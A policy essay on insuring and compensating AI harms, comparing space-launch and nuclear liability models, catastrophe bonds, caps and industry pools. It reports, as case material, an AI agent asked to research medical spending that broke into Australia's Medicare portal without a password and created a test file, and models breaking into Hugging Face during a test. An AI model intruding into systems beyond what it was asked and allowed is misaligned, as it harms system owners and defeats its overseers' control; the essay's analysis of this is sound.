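None of the best-known AI laws seems to make developers insure against harm to third parties. The EU AI Act requires liability insurance from the bodies that certify high-risk systems, but not from developers. California's act makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators keep adding to these laws, so it's worth checking newer texts, such as Illinois's SB 315. According to CSIS, AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. The European Commission, by contrast, withdrew its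 proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although a separate reform had extended product liability to software the year before.

### How much insurance should the licence require?

The United States starts its calculation of the maximum probable loss (MPL) by simulating a flight. Most inputs to that calculation have no good equivalent for a frontier model.

| What the calculation needs | A rocket launch | A frontier AI model |
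|---|---|---|
| A unit of activity | One flight | A task, a customer, a model or a year, with no obvious choice |
| An end | Soon after the flight | When the last copy stops running |
| Ways to fail | Failures of known parts | Dependent on users, instructions and connected software |
| People at risk | Those whom debris can reach | Anyone whom a user or agent can reach online |
| Cost of a failure | $3 million per casualty, plus property | From almost nothing to billions |

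The effect of a probability threshold depends heavily on the unit it applies to. The FAA counts third-party losses that have at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening per launch. Suppose a model carries out a billion tasks a year and the regulator applies that threshold to each task. A failure just rare enough to be excluded would still happen about 100 times a year. If the regulator applied the threshold to the whole year instead, it could exclude a failure only if the chance was below 1 in 10 million billion per task, a rate too low for any test to confirm.

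Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 because of it. If the losses are independent, about 100 companies lose money in a typical year and the total stays close to $10 million. If a single fault hits them all at once, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million in both cases, but the second requires about a hundred times as much cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

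Past losses give insurers little help. CSIS lists cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's settlement of a copyright dispute, and concludes that insurers have no stable average. But the list mixes different kinds of cases, including $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost after someone faked its executives with AI, and a $110 million defamation claim against Google, which is a demand and not a payment. Insurers might find a usable average for a narrower category, such as break-ins by AI agents. But none of the break-ins that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 did much damage, so insurers have almost no losses to average yet.

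A regulator could avoid the calculation by setting a fixed minimum, as France does for launches. An AI minimum could start at whatever insurers will sell and rise as they gain experience. It should vary with a developer's size, because a sum that OpenAI could easily afford could close a start-up. The drawback is that the government wouldn't know how far a loss might exceed the minimum.

The regulator could use scenarios to help set the amount of cover. It could describe a plausible accident, such as an agent that disables the billing systems of foreign hospitals, and add up what it would cost. If the accident hit 1,000 organisations at $100,000 each, the developer would need $100 million of cover. With 10,000 organisations, it would need $1 billion. The FAA's old overlay method, which estimated the cost of a single break-up, was a cruder version. A scenario leaves out whatever its writers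 failed to imagine, but developers and insurers can at least see the assumptions and dispute them.

I would therefore start with a fixed minimum and use scenarios to judge how far it falls short. An MPL for AI would look more precise than it is.

### What will insurers cover?

Much of today's insurance cover for AI is unintentional. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that did not mention AI or account for it in their premiums.

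Insurers are now removing that cover or gaining the right to remove it. American state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover merely because a victim alleged that AI was involved. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced generative AI exclusions in 2025, and the one for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. By July it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, however. AIG obtained one and says it has no current plans to use it.

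In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, reproduced a table showing whether eight common types of business insurance cover 14 AI risks. Policies excluded 90 of the 112 combinations, covered 13 and gave limited cover for nine. The 13 include physical injury and damage to tangible property, which are also the main kinds of damage that the Liability Convention covers. A host state that copied the Convention's definition of damage would therefore require the cover that insurers are most willing to sell, but it would leave out many of the losses that people expect from AI, such as fraud and business interruption.

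Frontier developers have trouble buying enough insurance of any kind. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI insurers generally offer $25 million to $50 million per customer. CSIS considers these limits alarmingly low, and they are low compared with the lawsuits the developers face.

OpenAI's $300 million of cover is large compared with what the space laws require. It is four times the cover France requires for a launch, at the exchange rate used earlier for the port accident, and three times the average American requirement in 2012. But the policy has to meet claims of many kinds, most of them probably domestic, and a copyright settlement the size of Anthropic's would be five times its limit. A licence should therefore require cover that pays only for harm to third parties abroad, so that a domestic lawsuit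 cannot exhaust it.

A host state should also be careful about copying the American rule that lets the government pay from the first dollar for claims that launch insurers usually exclude. Under a similar rule for AI, the government could end up paying for every new type of claim that insurers exclude.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. A captive adds no outside money unless it buys cover from other insurers. A regulator could still accept one if the law barred the developer's other creditors from claiming the captive's assets.

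Compulsory insurance is also supposed to make companies more careful, but the record of cyber insurance is discouraging. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, discussed by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to check their customers' security. AI insurers face the same problem because they cannot easily see how a developer tests or contains its models. A licensing authority that inspected developers could share its findings with insurers.

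### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not provide. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, and suggests that regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the proceeds in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go towards compensation and the investors would lose it.

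The commentary estimates the price as follows. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that loss for taking the risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. By one estimate, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

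The 2% expected loss is a guess. If the true figure were 10%, a return of 10% to 14% would barely cover it. If 2% is right, developers would be paying five to seven times the expected loss, which is expensive protection. In return, the host state would have money that is set aside before an accident and remains available if the developer goes bankrupt, which neither recourse nor an operator indemnity offers.

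The bonds need a clear rule for when they pay, and the Medicare break-in shows how hard it is to write one. A bond that paid only after a court awarded damages would have paid nothing, because no court has awarded any. Paying whenever an agent entered a government computer without permission would have meant paying for an incident that did very little harm. The commentary suggests freezing the money when a measurable event occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability. This is sensible, although victims might wait years for the money.

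AI Frontiers also argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but the commentary also gives another reason investors might avoid the bonds. An AI disaster would probably lower the price of AI shares too, so investors would lose money on both at once.

### Could the state get its money back?

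Recourse is fair in space law because the launching state may have to pay however careful it was. Under general international law, a host state would owe compensation for AI harm only if it had been careless itself, so the developer could reasonably object that recourse made it pay for the government's mistake. A statute could meet this objection by limiting recourse to what the developer would have owed the victims directly. The statute should also extend recourse to settlements that the state reaches without admitting liability, and give the developer a say in them. The French law leaves it uncertain whether recourse covers such settlements.

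Proving what happened would be harder with an AI system than with a rocket. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it by searching its own records, and its wider search covers 50 petabytes of data, according to newmoney's *AI agents*. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) puts the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day. Few victims could pay for such a search, and none would have the developer's records.

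A licence should therefore require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to report accidents quickly. If the records were missing, the law could presume the agent caused the damage. Australia plans to make AI companies report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*.

An AI policy would also have to cover harm that comes to light months or years after it happens. OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in 83 days after it happened, so a policy that ended after 30 days, as launch cover can, would have been useless.

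Published weights are a harder problem because the developer cannot see what other people do with their copies or recall them. In Tran's example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model with published weights. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is responsible. A host state could require a known company that adapts a model to promise to cover the state's liability, as Denmark can require of the buyer of a satellite in orbit. That would be impractical for the millions of anonymous people who can download a model. The developer would probably have to remain liable for a fixed period after publication and insure for the whole period at the start.

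It may be unfair to make developers repay the state for harm caused by customers' misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state actor had used AI to run an espionage campaign. If such a campaign targeted a French company, a strict copy of the space model could require the United States to pay France for China's spying and then allow the United States to recover the money from the developer. French space law bars the state from recovering money from an operator when the damage results from an attack on the state's own interests, while the nuclear treaties make operators liable even for terrorism. An intermediate rule seems best for AI. The developer would repay the state unless it could show that it had taken the precautions in its licence against that kind of misuse.

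Contracts currently shift the cost from developers to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, though it protects customers against some intellectual property claims. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and has to pay victims $10 million could recover only $200,000 from OpenAI. The clause does not bind victims who never signed it, but a host state that could pursue only the customer would recover very little, so the law would have to give the state a direct claim against the developer.

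The largest developers could meet a substantial claim. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own resources, according to CSIS. Smaller companies could not, and even a large developer might collapse after an accident that destroyed confidence in its models. The state would then have little chance of recovering a large payment.

### What could Australia have claimed?

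An OpenAI employee or system had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept access, according to the email that Information Age quotes.

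The only obvious claimant is the Australian government, since no patient seems to have lost anything. It had to investigate the break-in, repair the portal, set up a task force and carry out a review. Under the Liability Convention's definition of damage, it would probably recover none of these costs, because nobody was injured and the agent damaged no property in the ordinary sense. A treaty or statute on AI would have to expressly cover the cost of investigating and restoring computer systems.

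Even then, Australia could not claim the cost of repairing the portal, because the flaw was there before the agent found it and Services Australia would have had to fix it anyway. Australia would have a better claim for the cost of the investigation, much like Canada's claim for the cost of finding and clearing debris from Cosmos 954.

No claim or estimate of the loss seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force. Albanese called the direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. By the end of September, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have targeted them, so other small claims are possible. If each organisation spent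 $50,000 on an investigation, the total would be about $5 million, which OpenAI could easily pay without insurance.

The layers would matter in a worse accident. Suppose the agent had erased payment records and cost Australia $800 million, and the United States had accepted liability by treaty and paid in full. Suppose also that OpenAI had to carry $300 million of insurance and that its operator cap was the same amount. The table shows what the United States could recover under each model, in millions of dollars.

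| Model | If the insurer pays | If the policy excludes AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| American: the state is an insured party | 300 | 0 |
| French: insured party, with recourse up to the cap | 300 | 300 |
| British: operator indemnity up to the cap | 300 | 300 |
| British, if a licence breach caused the damage | 800 | 800 |

In space law, recourse adds little after an ordinary accident, because the insurer normally pays. With AI, insurers may well refuse to pay, so a host state that relied only on being an insured party could recover nothing. The French and British models would protect the state much better, provided the developer could pay.

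The last row depends on how the regulator writes the licence. If the licence requires that agents never leave their test environment, almost every accident of this kind would be a breach, and the developer would rarely keep its cap. Careful developers would keep the cap if the licence instead required reasonable steps to contain their agents. Australia is considering a similar standard for a new criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a developer's own model from doing harm.

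It is unclear whether OpenAI broke existing Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it did not, but also that the federal police never investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions. Prosecutors might struggle, though, to apply a law about human intent to an agent that nobody had told to break in. A compensation scheme that did not require proof of fault would avoid that question, except when the host state wanted to remove the developer's cap.

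## Should a state pay for AI losses above a cap?

A host state that licenses AI developers and requires them to carry insurance still has to decide who pays when a loss exceeds the insurance. In France and the United Kingdom, a space operator normally pays up to a cap and the state pays the rest. Most proposals for state cover of AI losses draw instead on the American law on nuclear accidents, which makes the rest of the industry contribute before the public does.

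### How American reactor owners share a loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for members of the public after a nuclear accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), it divides the loss at a large reactor as follows:

1. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million, which is the most cover that the market sells.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in an industry pool share the next $15 billion equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can bring the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.
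3. The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

Reactor owners pay into the pool only after an accident has used up the insurance, and they pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would therefore take more than six years. The yearly limit protects the owners' finances, but it could delay payments to victims.

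Congress has to approve any payment above the nuclear liability cap, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from. According to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress promises only to "thoroughly review" a larger accident and do what is necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public". Victims of a very large nuclear accident would therefore depend on a vote, as victims of an American launch accident do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, overstates the commitment when it describes the third layer as the government's.

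The government has a firmer duty for reactors below 100 megawatts, which don't belong to the pool. It pays for damage above their compulsory insurance, up to a total of $560 million, the same total as in the original 1957 scheme. For large reactors, money from other companies has since replaced the government's contribution.

No accident has reached the pool. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The private layer worked well, but the other two layers are untested. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of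 damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, so nearly half the compensation would depend on Congress.

### The main proposals for AI

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adapts nuclear law to AI disasters that insurers could still cover, and his *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a public programme for those they could not. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests three tiers. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal layer but hold it in reserve.

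| Proposal | Losses covered | Private layers | State layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, nuclear comparison | Events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe | The developer's compulsory insurance, with a cap on its liability | Left to the public programme |
| Trout, public programme | Disasters too large to insure | A fee to the government for each training run | The loss itself, with no stated threshold or limit |
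| Stetler | Losses from frontier models | Compulsory insurance, then an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses | Reinsurance for rare, extreme losses |
| CSIS | Catastrophic losses from the failure of a widely used model | About $500 million of private money, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions | Losses above the pool |

Trout's public programme would resemble a compulsory insurer run by the government:

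1. Every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power has to join.
2. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
3. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, the government asks experts how likely such models are to cause each disaster. The developers have to answer too.
4. The answers determine the fee for each training run.

If the experts put the chance of a €20 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000 per model, a fee equal to the expected loss would be €20 million. At 1 in 10,000 it would be €2 million, and at 1 in 100 it would be €200 million.

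Developers know more than anyone about their own models, but they have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would therefore pay respondents using a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to answer "1 in 1,000" and 30% do, that answer earns a reward. In theory, respondents who expect most others to be honest earn the most by being honest themselves. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

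The scoring rule rewards experts for honest answers, which may still be wrong. If most experts sincerely make the same mistake, the government pays them for it and sets the wrong fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Some of the fees would go back to developers to fund safety research, under a formula that favours projects with several backers. If four developers each gave €1 million to a project, the formula would add €12 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave the whole €4 million.

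Reactor owners share only the losses from very large nuclear accidents, whereas Stetler's industry pool would cover regular losses and leave the extreme ones to the federal government. The nuclear arrangement seems better for AI. Ordinary insurers can handle regular losses once they have data on them, and a pool for such losses would make careful developers pay for other companies' everyday mistakes.

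CSIS follows the nuclear model more closely, but it takes its sums from a diagram by Trout and colleagues, who label the proportions illustrative. It is more exact about when the state should pay, proposing that a statute define the kind of model failure that counts, the total loss that activates the federal layer, and the official who certifies the event. As a warning, CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which spent years in court over whether an insurance exclusion for acts of war applied to its $1.4 billion claim after a 2017 cyberattack.

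### What a state guarantee would achieve

A guarantee matters most when the developer has run out of money. Suppose an agent built by a small company wipes the records of hospitals in several countries. Liability without proof of fault gives the hospitals a claim, and compulsory insurance may pay them a few hundred million euros in total. If their losses run to billions, only a large industry pool or a government could pay the rest.

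Supporters also expect a guarantee to bring insurers into the market. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among its criteria for an insurable risk. CSIS points out that insurers were willing to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism only after governments agreed to absorb the largest losses. Nuclear cover from insurers is now cheap. In 2025 the average site paid about $1.5 million for its $500 million of cover, or 0.3% of the insured amount.

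Even without a state guarantee, an insurer that sells a developer €240 million of cover can lose no more than that on the policy. Its larger worry is that one faulty model will lead to claims on thousands of policies at once. A guarantee that protects only the developer doesn't solve this, because the developer's customers have policies too. The state would have to either reinsure the insurers' combined losses or let victims claim only from the developer. Trout recommends making the developer the only defendant, partly because this would reduce insurers' total exposure.

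The host state may also have to pay anyway. A future treaty could make it liable to foreign victims, as the Liability Convention does for launches. Trout argues that even without a treaty, no government can credibly promise to refuse all help to its own citizens after a disaster. A state that is likely to pay does better to agree the terms beforehand, while it can still charge a fee and demand safety measures. Trout and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income, though only over a period in which no accident has exceeded the insurance.

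These are good reasons to ensure that victims are paid, but much weaker reasons to let a wealthy developer stop paying at a cap.

### What it would cost

An AI developer that pays only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it, and the same is true of a space operator. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme, which they call a "straight subsidy", has had this effect.

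Tran warns that public schemes could let developers keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses, and that countries might compete to offer the weakest rules. The British government capped what space operators owe it partly because it feared such competition. Tran finds that few scholars support schemes funded entirely by the state, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

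Correlated losses make the public bill hard to predict and the insurance requirement hard to set. In an illustration from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a shared fault adds $5 billion to a provider's expected yearly claims. If that reflects a 1% yearly chance of a fault that costs 10 million customers $50,000 each, claims would total $500 billion in the year the fault occurred. Tax revenue would probably fall at the same time. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if companies stopped using AI and insurers withdrew.

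Some losses would be larger than any government could pay. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, and many experts worry that AI could help someone start a pandemic. Trout accepts that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either, but his programme would still charge developers for the risk to give them a reason to reduce it. For disasters on that scale, the fee is in effect a tax on dangerous activity, and a government should not present it as insurance.

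The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* suggests dealing with uninsurable risks through punitive damages, which are court awards larger than the harm done. In law professor Gabriel Weil's version, courts would award them after a smaller accident that pointed to a much larger danger. If an accident did €10 million of harm but had a 1% chance of doing €50 billion, a court might add €500 million. Trout doubts that courts could estimate such odds consistently, and thinks the awards might violate the United States Constitution. The first objection is fair, but his own survey would have to estimate similar odds.

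A government can avoid making a promise it cannot keep by setting a maximum on its guarantee. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests an exercise that could help choose the figure. Under the American terrorism programme, insurers are asked to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack, such as a bomb in a port. The government could ask insurers to do the same for imaginary AI disasters. As in space law, though, a maximum would not limit what the government owed other states under a treaty.

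### Is €60 million a sensible cap for an AI developer?

A cap of €60 million can keep a small launch company insurable, but it is small relative to a leading AI developer's revenue. Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. That is about $90 million a day. At the exchange rate used in the earlier examples, the cap is $75 million, or about 20 hours of revenue.

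Three years earlier, the same cap would have been a heavy burden, because Anthropic's total 2023 revenue was $41 million. A fixed cap can become far too low within a few years, so a host state should tie it to the developer's size and recalculate it every year.

A developer's ability to pay depends on more than its revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A €5 billion claim ($6.25 billion) would have used about 5% of those holdings.

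Even so, Anthropic could run short of money after a serious accident, because it has promised to spend far more than it holds. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calls its commitments a "$441 billion asterisk", while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The two figures may cover different things, but either is several times the company's cash. Investors can also change their minds quickly. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

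The nuclear precedents would lead to very different caps. Price-Anderson limits the industry's liability to the insurance available, including the pool. Without a pool, the same rule would have capped OpenAI's liability in 2025 at about $300 million, its reported insurance cover. Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, which might mean a cap of more than $100 billion for Anthropic. He also wants developers to insure their liability, but insurers could not cover nearly that much. Trout and colleagues expect private insurance markets to come under strain in the low tens of billions of dollars.

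A cap that high would hardly limit a rich developer's liability. That is reasonable, because such a company has little need for public protection. A cap of €5 billion is a compromise. It is large enough to matter to Anthropic and is 83 times the usual French cap.

### A €20 billion accident

Suppose a developer's agent disables payment systems in several countries and does €20 billion of damage. The example compares a €60 million cap, a €5 billion cap, and a €5 billion cap with an industry pool, on these assumptions:

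- A rich developer can pay whatever it owes. A small one has €1 billion of its own.
- The insurance is €60 million under the lower cap and €240 million under the higher one. The larger sum equals OpenAI's reported cover.
- The pool has five members, including the developer responsible. Each owes up to €2 billion for one accident.
- The state pays the victims whatever nobody else does.

The table shows who finally bears the loss, in billions of euros.

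| Developer | Design | Insurer | Developer's own funds | Other pool members | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | €60 million cap | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 19.94 |
| Rich | €5 billion cap | 0.24 | 4.76 | 0 | 15.00 |
| Rich | €5 billion cap and pool | 0.24 | 6.76 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| Small | €60 million cap | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 19.94 |
| Small | €5 billion cap | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0 | 18.76 |
| Small | €5 billion cap and pool | 0.24 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 10.76 |

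With a €60 million cap, taxpayers bear 99.7% of the loss and the rich developer pays only its premium. The higher cap saves the state €4.94 billion if the developer is rich, but only €1.18 billion if it is small.

The pool saves the state more than the higher cap does, because the pool still pays when the developer responsible has no money left. Adding it saves another €10 billion in the first case and €8 billion in the second.

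These savings depend on the other members being able to pay. The nuclear pool spreads $15 billion over 95 reactors, whereas five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to match it. A disaster at one developer could also frighten away the others' customers, so all five might be short of money at the same time. A government could reduce the strain by paying victims immediately and collecting from the members over several years.

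How much the small developer's victims recover also depends on how the law words the guarantee. If it covered only the part of a judgment above the cap, as the French space guarantee does, and there were no pool, nobody would pay the €3.76 billion between the most the developer could pay and the cap.

### Can better rules keep developers careful?

A correctly priced fee removes the subsidy, but it makes a developer more careful only if care lowers the fee. Trout criticises the old nuclear fee because it depended only on a reactor's power output. The fee he recommends has a similar weakness because it is based on the computing power used in training. Two developers that used the same amount could pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards. He does mention individual fees, so the survey could cover each developer's safeguards.

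Charging per training run also does not reflect how the developer later tests and runs the model. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test, for example. A yearly fee on the operating licence would suit these risks better, because the regulator could raise it after a poor inspection.

**A higher retained loss.** A developer's retained loss is the part it has to bear before anyone else pays. Suppose a precaution would halve a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of the €20 billion accident, a benefit to society worth €10 million a year on average. Leaving insurance aside, the precaution would save a rich developer an average of €30,000 a year with a €60 million cap and €2.5 million a year with a €5 billion cap.

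With the pool, the developer would save €3.5 million a year and the other members would save €4 million between them, so the other members would have a good reason to check that the developer was being careful. Nuclear companies check on each other through an industry body that inspects plants. In one case described by Trout, the body's warnings went unheeded, so it took them to the company's board and the regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they might resist inspection by rivals. An independent inspector paid by the pool could avoid that problem.

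*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends making developers buy large amounts of cover for specific catastrophic risks and barring them from meeting the requirement with their own captive insurers. Outside insurers would then assess the risk and provide money for losses, but only to the extent that they are willing to sell the cover.

Losing the cap after a safety breach threatens only developers with more money than the cap. In the example, a rich developer would risk another €15 billion, but a small one would lose its €1 billion either way. Unlike the British space rules, an AI law should remove the developer's protection without removing the victims'. American nuclear law does something similar for contractors that run government sites. The government can cover their full liability for an accident, up to $16.6 billion, but it can also fine them for safety violations,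 and staff who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties.

An expiry date makes legislators review a guarantee but rarely ends it. Congress has extended the power to cover new reactors five times, most recently by 40 years to 2065, and it keeps renewing the launch guarantee too. A better rule would raise the developer's share every year unless the legislature voted to stop the increase, so that public exposure would fall if legislators did nothing.

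CSIS argues that a federal layer held in reserve would cost nothing if nobody needed it. The state would pay nothing in that case, but developers could take less care as soon as they expected it to step in. CSIS also warns against authorising the layer before there is enough data on losses, which is a good reason to start with the insurance and the pool.

With uncapped recourse, the state could guarantee payment to victims and still recover the full cost from the developer. In the example, without a pool, the state would pay €19.76 billion after the insurer's contribution. It would eventually recover all of that from a rich developer, but only €1 billion from a small one, leaving the state to bear €18.76 billion. A €5 billion cap would not change what the small developer pays or what the state bears in that case, but it would save the rich developer €15 billion.

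Investors would object that a single accident could ruin a company that a cap would have saved. The state could partly meet that objection by collecting the money in yearly instalments, as the nuclear pool does. Insurers would have less reason to object, because each policy would still have its own limit. A developer might move to a country with a cap, although that would matter less if the countries where it sold its services also demanded proof that it could pay.

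The government might also be reluctant to collect from an important national company. An AI law should therefore make recovery automatic, which French space law does not, and require a legislative vote to waive it.

Uncapped recourse does not solve the problem of a small developer running a model that could cause far more damage than the developer could pay for. The host state should require such a developer to join the pool before licensing the model. The other members would have to pay for the developer's accidents, so they would have a reason to object if it seemed careless.
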